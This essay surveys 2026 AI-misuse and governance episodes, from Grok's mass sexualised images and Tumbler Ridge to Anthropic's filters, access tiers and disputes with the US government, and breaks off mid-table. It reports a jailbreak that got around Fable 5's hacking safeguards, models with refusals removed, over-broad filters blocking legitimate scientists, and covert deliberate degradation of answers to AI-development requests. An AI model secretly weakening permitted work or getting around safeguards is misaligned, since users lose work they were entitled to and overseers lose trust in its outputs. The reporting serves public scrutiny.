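Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. This took nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted images of men and children, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It based this estimate on a random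 sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised.

The center also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children, or one every 41 seconds according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That estimate must rest on about 100 sampled images, so it could be off by around a fifth in either direction by chance alone, and by more if ages were misjudged. The estimates were also not limited to illegal images. One image the center found was a schoolgirl's selfie altered to show her in a bikini, which is plainly abusive, but a court might not class every such picture as child sexual abuse material.

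The backlash began within days. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary blocks on Grok. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) notes that further restrictions followed after Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, called the situation "disgusting and shameful". These were technical limits on editing pictures to undress people, which X added on 14 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day and demanded two days later that xAI stop producing such images.

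X took 11 days to impose a paywall and 16 to restrict the edits themselves. So many people complained at once that nobody can tell whose complaints mattered most. The two estimates of millions of images can't have prompted these changes, because both came out afterwards, on 22 January, but people could already see the pictures in their feeds.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The paywall was a weak measure. It may have made abusers easier to trace, since they had to give payment details, but Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, later argued that it "simply made that generation profitable". The limits of 14 January addressed the problem more directly, but they applied to X, and Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app could still be used afterwards to undress real people in images.

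In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on Grok's platform. This means that nobody had removed the content, but it doesn't prove that Grok would still make more. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November. Neither check counted images as the January studies did, so they can't show how far the total fell. It probably fell a long way on X, where users had been able to make such images with one tap.

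xAI's own rule is also hard for software to apply. On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. A photorealistic picture doesn't show whether its subject is real. A developer can avoid the problem by refusing to sexualise any realistic picture, and Virginia says most major developers do something like this.

### What the regulators achieved

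X is very easy to identify, but by early December 2026 neither the British nor the EU investigation had reached a decision.

Ofcom's difficulty was partly legal. On 3 February it said that its investigation covered X but not xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) attributes this to the Online Safety Act, which limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X had kept deepfakes from spreading, but it had much less power over the separate app where the undressing reportedly continued.

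According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulators' decisions, Ofcom then audited Grok on X in February and March with its own accounts and devices, and in October narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, but the quick repair is good evidence that a regulator can get results from a known company without fining it. Ofcom could in principle fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain.

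The European Commission had stronger rules but still had not finished. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one of them it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. There were an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or roughly 30 to 40 million per team member. X wrote the reports itself and was able to launch the feature without having assessed Grok in them.

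On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, including X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), under ordinary consumer protection law. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia calls X's January statements about its fixes false or misleading, because users could still make sexual images through the separate app and website. The state also quotes Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was under age.

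The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). No court has decided who is right.

The possible penalties are modest. Oregon can ask for up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and wants the court to count each misleading statement or omission separately, so 40 violations would cost at most $1 million. Virginia's limit is $2,500. Both states also want the companies to give up any gains from the violations, which could cost far more than the penalties, and a court could order changes to how Grok works.

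A scandal may not hurt the company. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. This is only a suspicion, but xAI had promoted Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refuse, so it has less reputation to lose than Anthropic would. Public pressure worked on X when complaints came from many places at once and some countries cut off access, and criticism alone might have done very little.

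### Nudify sites over the same period

Many websites without a well-known owner offer the same abuse. These "nudify" services remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos, and some turn a photo into an explicit video.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on which rule applies to the offender. Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) reported that morning that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

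The first day of a ban is too early to judge it fairly, but the sites had been operating while governments were confronting X, and they had many customers.

| | Grok on X | Leading nudify sites |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | Over 38 million visits in October 2026 |
| Operator | Large, named companies | Often small and offshore |
| What changed | Paywall after 11 days, limits on editing after 16 | One of the ten apparently offline when the EU ban began |
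| Whom officials can press | The operator | Mostly the companies that supply it or send it visitors |

The first row compares visits with images, which are different units. If one visit in ten produced an image, the sites would make 3.8 million images a month, which is more than Grok made in its worst 11 days but at a slower rate. Nobody seems to know whether people who lost the feature on X moved to these sites.

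Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites. To avoid harming anyone, they uploaded a realistic AI-made picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight started generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed the result for free. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming that the person had consented. The test can't prove that the sites broke the ban, because the ban protects identifiable people. In theory, a site might block photos of real people and accept invented ones, but it's hard to see how it would tell them apart.

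At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Like xAI, Alibaba is a large, known company with assets. But if the operators run their own copies, Alibaba cannot add a restriction on day 16, and public pressure could only influence what it publishes next.

Officials therefore approach the known companies whose services the sites use. The Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban began. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running adverts for the platform behind one of the sites. Those companies can withdraw their services, as Cloudflare and Namecheap did when police closed booter sites, though many booters soon came back.

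The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation wants the law to require such help. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), its researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. The 50 include eight women who appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 members whose name or portrait appeared beside links to a nudify tool. The report criticises EU law for placing its strongest duties on the largest platforms when most of this harm occurs on small sites. It proposes duties for app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars, and recommends that the ban cover misuse of open-weight models.

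In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. This warning is also aimed at companies that a regulator can identify and reach. It could keep the images from spreading on large platforms without stopping anyone from making them at home.

### Tumbler Ridge

xAI was slow to stop a problem with Grok that everyone could see. In OpenAI's case, nobody outside the company knew for eight months that there was anything to ask about.

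On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automatic systems flagged conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, its threshold for a referral. It contacted the police after the shooting.

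Most of the safeguards had worked as designed. Software flagged the conversations, people read them and OpenAI closed the account. OpenAI later found that the attacker had returned to ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account, which its systems had missed.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and within a week of the newspaper report the company wrote to him with a list of changes. It had loosened its criteria so that staff could refer a user who had not named a target, a method and a time. It promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It also said that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

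It is uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home over concerns about mental health, and had once taken guns from it and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act differently, or they might only have added it to their file.

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in British Columbia and California. Their argument depends on what the company knew from reviewing conversations. Without that review, there would have been no internal discussion for a newspaper to reveal. As with the Prodigy ruling, holding companies liable for what they notice gives them a reason not to look, so a reporting law would also need to require some monitoring.

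### The case against reporting more people

OpenAI defended its original threshold for referring users to police by saying that too many referrals could invade users' privacy and distress young people and their families when officers turn up unannounced. The worry is reasonable because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it.

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people in a year over violent conversations, and ten of them would go on to attack someone.

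| Threshold | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 20% |
| Loose | 8 of 10 | 396 of 990 | 2% |

The looser rule finds three more attackers and sends the police to 376 more people who would have hurt nobody. If each visit is a short conversation with a trained officer, many people would accept that trade. It looks worse if armed police arrive at the home of a suicidal teenager, or if officers with 404 reports to read give each report less attention. The example also assumes a generously high proportion of attackers. If one person in 1,000 were an attacker instead of ten, and reviewers were no more accurate, about 98% of reports would be wrong under the strict rule and more than 99% under the loose one.

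People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expect it to call the police. Some would talk to a doctor instead, some to nobody, and some to a model on their own computer that can't report them.

OpenAI counted more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the company does not seem to be overwhelming the police. But nobody can tell whether the new referral threshold is better than the old one without knowing how many of those people were dangerous. Police forces could help by publishing what their follow-ups found, with names removed.

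If the attacker had used a downloaded model, no company would have flagged the use in June 2025, and there would have been no decision to criticise or policy to change. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI did not save anyone in Tumbler Ridge with what it knew. But the same knowledge gives the company a chance to act on the next case, and it now has strong reasons to do so.

### Altered models on Hugging Face

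Hugging Face is also a known company, but it usually can't see what people do with the models they download from it. Chris Stokel-Walker (2026), in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, reported that the site hosted more than 6,500 altered models in July 2026. Hugging Face removed one of them after receiving questions.

The removal fits the theory that a known company responds when someone asks, but it also suggests that one question achieves little. The deleted file was one of 6,500, or about 0.015%, and deleting it does nothing about existing copies. A model host can't do anything similar to X's restriction of 14 January, which applied at once to everyone who used Grok on X, whatever they had made before.

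Hugging Face may have good reasons to leave many of the others alone. Researchers use altered models to study how refusals work, and the uploader of the abliterated Kimi K3 lists safety research among the model's purposes. But a host that acts only on complaints lets journalists choose which files it examines. Reviewing all 6,500 models at 15 minutes each would take about 1,600 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person. Deciding what to forbid would be harder, because criminals can use the same altered model to prepare attacks that defenders use to analyse them.

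Hugging Face could also keep models whose refusals someone has removed but require people to log in and request access before downloading them. Its site already lets uploaders set this requirement. A determined person would find a copy on another site, but casual users would have to identify themselves, and the booter and PayPal evidence suggests that some wouldn't bother. No journalist could have got even the one file taken down if it had been circulating on an anonymous file-sharing network.

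### Pressure needs something to see

X posted Grok's pictures in public, where two organisations could count them. Hugging Face lists its models on public pages. OpenAI made its decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker privately, and outsiders learned of it only because somebody told a newspaper after eight people had died.

Most misuse of a hosted chatbot resembles OpenAI's case more than X's. Only the provider can see a fraudster's conversations with Claude or ChatGPT, so public pressure is likely to be weakest against the ordinary failures of a provider's monitoring. Reporters and campaign groups can shame a company over what its product shows publicly, but to learn about misuse in private conversations they depend on leaks, lawsuits and inspectors with a legal right to see the records.

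## What provider controls cost legitimate users

A provider that tries harder to catch misuse also hinders more legitimate users. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos make this unusually easy to see because they are two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has automatic filters for hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos has some of those filters lifted, and only vetted users can use it.

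### Refused work

When Fable's filters flag a request, Anthropic's apps usually pass it to a less capable Opus model and tell the user. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. It admitted making the filters stricter than ideal to release the model sooner, and said that for the time being the filters would flag most requests about biology and chemistry.

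That average covers large differences between users. Someone who plans holidays with Fable may never see a block, while a toxicologist may see one in every conversation. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic warns security workers to expect "high fallback rates" and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

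According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a general test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so Fable's filters lower its score by only 0.7 percentage points. But in the hacking tests at the June launch, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions from September. Anthropic had decided within three months that it could do without most of these interventions. The reduction is the best available measure of how overly broad the first filter was, though it doesn't show whether the narrower filter misses more dangerous requests.

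The filters also check files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. This can happen to a security analyst who only wants to know what an attacker's code did, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those in biology, so a biologist pays even when the filter blocks a request by mistake. Anthropic says the charges disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges only in the categories with the fewest false alarms.

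### Stored conversations

Monitoring reduces users' privacy even when nothing gets blocked. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers, although the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It said it would not train new models on the data, would log every time a person looked at it, and would delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

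An AI provider has a good reason to keep records, since an attacker can spread a plan over many harmless-looking requests. But some organisations have promised their own clients that no outside company will keep their data. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form for security professionals seeking a less restricted model, excluded organisations whose contracts ruled out data retention.

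Stored data can also interest governments, which already ask OpenAI for the content of users' data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts.

Anthropic plans to address this by storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls, while automatic checks still look for misuse. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, and in November the system was still not generally available. The system would meet much of the objection from large organisations, but it would not help a person with an ordinary subscription who would rather not have a company keep a conversation about their health.

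### Countries and employers

Some people can't use a provider's models for any purpose. Governments can impose such restrictions, as the United States did on foreign nationals in June 2026, but providers also impose their own. For example, the scientists who redesigned venoms and toxins with Claude lost their accounts because of where they were.

Access can also depend on a user's employer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Mythos Preview, the first model in the series, would go to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. A security engineer at JPMorganChase could therefore use the model, while an equally skilled one at a bank outside the project could not. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, which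 still left most of the world without access.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see. It applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable would answer these requests less well, because Anthropic would alter the user's prompt or use steering vectors, which change a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. The original wording, preserved in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was that Fable "will not fall back to a different model".

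Anthropic estimated that its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed them in a 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, and critics found the disclosure within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the practice "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

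The next day, Anthropic told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and said it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic kept the restriction, but the change log in its *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, records that these requests now go to an Opus model and that the app notifies the user.

The one advantage of keeping a safeguard secret is that attackers can't use visible blocks to learn which wording to change. That might justify some secrecy in safeguards against biological weapons, but this safeguard was aimed at other AI developers. Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals who might not have comparable safeguards. It also has a commercial interest in slowing them down, and users couldn't tell which reason had weakened their answer.

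Judging by the small percentage alone understates the damage. A researcher can respond to a refusal by using another tool, but may build on a deliberately poor answer without realizing it. Once a provider admits to giving such answers, anyone who gets a bad one has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Public pressure worked in about two days here, compared with the 16 days X took to restrict Grok's edits, but only because Anthropic had published the practice.

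### How tiered access works

Anthropic mainly helps the professionals it blocks by checking who they are. Suppose a check of identity and occupation lets through 80% of the legitimate users a filter would block, but only 5% of the misusers. The filter would then stop 95% as many misusers as before but only 20% as many legitimate users, so Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio would rise almost fivefold.

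Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the process that has applied to security work since 6 October. An applicant needs a paid account. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their work, and organisations must also confirm that they take certain precautions. These include replacing their API keys at least every seven days, which is sensible given the trade in stolen keys. If Anthropic approves the application, the customer's administrator usually has to switch on access for particular staff.

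| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main extra checks | None beyond those above | Proof of expertise, such as certifications or past test reports | Detailed review with the US government |
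| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers cover Mythos and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. Even approved users may not use these models for extortion or denial-of-service attacks, and the biology filters stay on.

Approval can be quick. A security researcher who writes for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning in the programme's early weeks and approved that afternoon. But people who work alone can get only the lowest tier, even if they test clients' defences for a living. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. An approved firm's customers can receive finished work but can't prompt the model themselves. Anthropic still blocks some permitted work, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion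 if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Biologists have waited longer. Anthropic's separate programme for life scientists was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs, although researchers could apply by November.

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa reports that on 30 April OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders. People who can't show that they do defensive work therefore can't use the model. OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos, so its reversal suggests that concern about such models is more than Anthropic's marketing.

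These schemes help established professionals most. Users have to give up more privacy to get fewer refusals. The schemes also let a company decide who counts as a defender, which supporters of public rules object to.

### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos by promising that defenders would use the head start to fix software. The best public evidence is its own ledger of flaws that Claude models found in open-source programs. The people who maintain such programs are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, seven months after Project Glasswing began:

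| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the same ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count.

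The ledger includes a flaw's details only after the maintainer has had time to repair it, so some patched flaws may not yet be labeled "fixed". That would explain at least part of the gap. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found 202 flaws marked as fixed when Anthropic claimed 421 patches. Since then, VulnCheck's count has risen by 15 and Anthropic's by 208, so repairs seem to have almost stopped by VulnCheck's count but to be continuing steadily by Anthropic's.

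VulnCheck also doubts the quality of the findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% confirmed as real is much higher, but it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix, according to the company's *About this dashboard* (2026).

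Early access creates work for maintainers who never asked for Mythos, because sorting good reports from bad ones takes time. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports, or 63%, straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. If assessing a report takes two hours, all 5,087 would take over 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

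In its defence, Anthropic argues in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. It also said that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

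The ledger mostly records what Anthropic did with its own model, so it is poor evidence about what other defenders did with early access. The partners' repairs may have protected far more people, but outsiders have to take the companies' word for most of them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld details and just said "trust us". The ledger partly addresses this by including a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details.

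Early access has had some public benefit, since hundreds of flaws in public software now have patches. But the head start has been too short for most of the repairs. Leading open models catch up with closed ones at hacking in roughly half a year, and after seven months only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. The lead over open models may last longer this time because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Maintainers also received many of the reports only recently, so they have had little time to fix those flaws.

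Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The deadline may speed up repairs, but if maintainers can't meet it, publishing the flaws could help attackers before users are safe.

### Running a model locally

A security tester or biologist who runs an open-weight model on their own machine avoids many of these burdens. No provider stores the conversation, asks for a passport or checks who employs them. The tester can remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't secretly weaken the copy later.

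The tester also gets a less capable model, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in July's hacking tests. K3 might still be more useful than a stronger model that refuses, especially for reading logs or analysing malware. It is less useful for the purpose of Project Glasswing, which was to find flaws that only the best models can find.

Most individuals can't afford the hardware to run K3. If they pay a hosting company to run it, they again have to trust a provider's promises about storage and filtering.

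Having the weights does not reveal everything the developer did, either. Moonshot announced that it had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but another developer could do the same without telling anyone. Testing could show users that the model was bad at hacking, but they might never learn whether that was deliberate.

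## When a government commands the provider

People who use a hosted model depend on its provider, and the provider has to obey its government. Officials who can find and sue a company can also give it orders. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model that the company wanted to sell. Earlier that year, the US Department of Defense had tried to make Anthropic permit uses that the company wanted to forbid.

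### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, a less restricted form of the same model, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order relied on export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* cites a report that the order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

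Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The program got an answer at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, so the withdrawal took less than five hours.

The letter contained no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, where officials worried about foreign adversaries getting such hacking abilities.

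Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the software flaws Fable had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one example of attack code, and every model Anthropic tried could produce it, even its small Haiku 4.5.

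Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But dozens of cybersecurity leaders also told the government that the weakness was not unique to Fable 5. Their letter asked officials to reverse the order and warned that taking away such a good defensive tool was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly.

If they were right, a hacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model, and the suspension prevented almost no harm of the kind Amazon had demonstrated. Officials may have feared that worse weaknesses would follow, which is reasonable because Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But Anthropic expects the same of every other provider's safeguards, and the order covered only Anthropic's models.

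Some people suspected a political motive for the order, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks meant that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that suited it. But if Anthropic was exaggerating, the government had little reason to ban Fable 5.

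Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. He called the order "cartoonish" either way. Written reasons for the order would have made it easier to judge which explanation was right.

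### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 was still unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so legitimate users paid part of the price of the settlement. The company also committed itself to:

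- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research

Some of these promises continued work Anthropic was already doing, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. Outsiders therefore can't tell which ones the government insisted on.

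Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily people could learn the technique. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. Companies that help write such a scale have an interest in lenient scores, but in June neither Anthropic nor the government could cite an agreed threshold.

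According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the United States has no set process for approving leading models. The firm advises businesses to plan for models disappearing suddenly and suggests they may need open models they can own.

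### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive hacking, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

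In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. If he was right about the law, "lawful" was a weak limit, because it would allow kinds of surveillance that legislators had never considered.

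Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei on 24 February that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case for the Pentagon more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that commanders face when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon official also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception. If so, the worry about delays in an emergency was fair.

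Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noticed that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

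### A gatekeeper with almost no gate

Anthropic had far less control over the Pentagon's use of its model than over an ordinary customer's. It supplied the model to the department or its contractors, who ran it on their own secure systems. Anthropic could not read the prompts or see the risk scores that the military version's monitoring software recorded. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

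The two prohibitions therefore existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. Much like Moonshot after the release of Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic was identifiable but could not affect what happened next. It could only decide how to train the next version and whether to supply it.

The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. Hegseth had told Amodei there were many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", although he was criticising a rival. Whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous killing depends largely on what OpenAI and other suppliers agreed to.

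If nobody else had a comparable model, Anthropic's refusal would matter more and would look more like the veto Hegseth complained about. By May the government was trying to work out how to use Anthropic's Mythos against cyber threats while defending the supply-chain label in court, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The better Anthropic's models are, the harder it is to argue that the state can buy from someone else.

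### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
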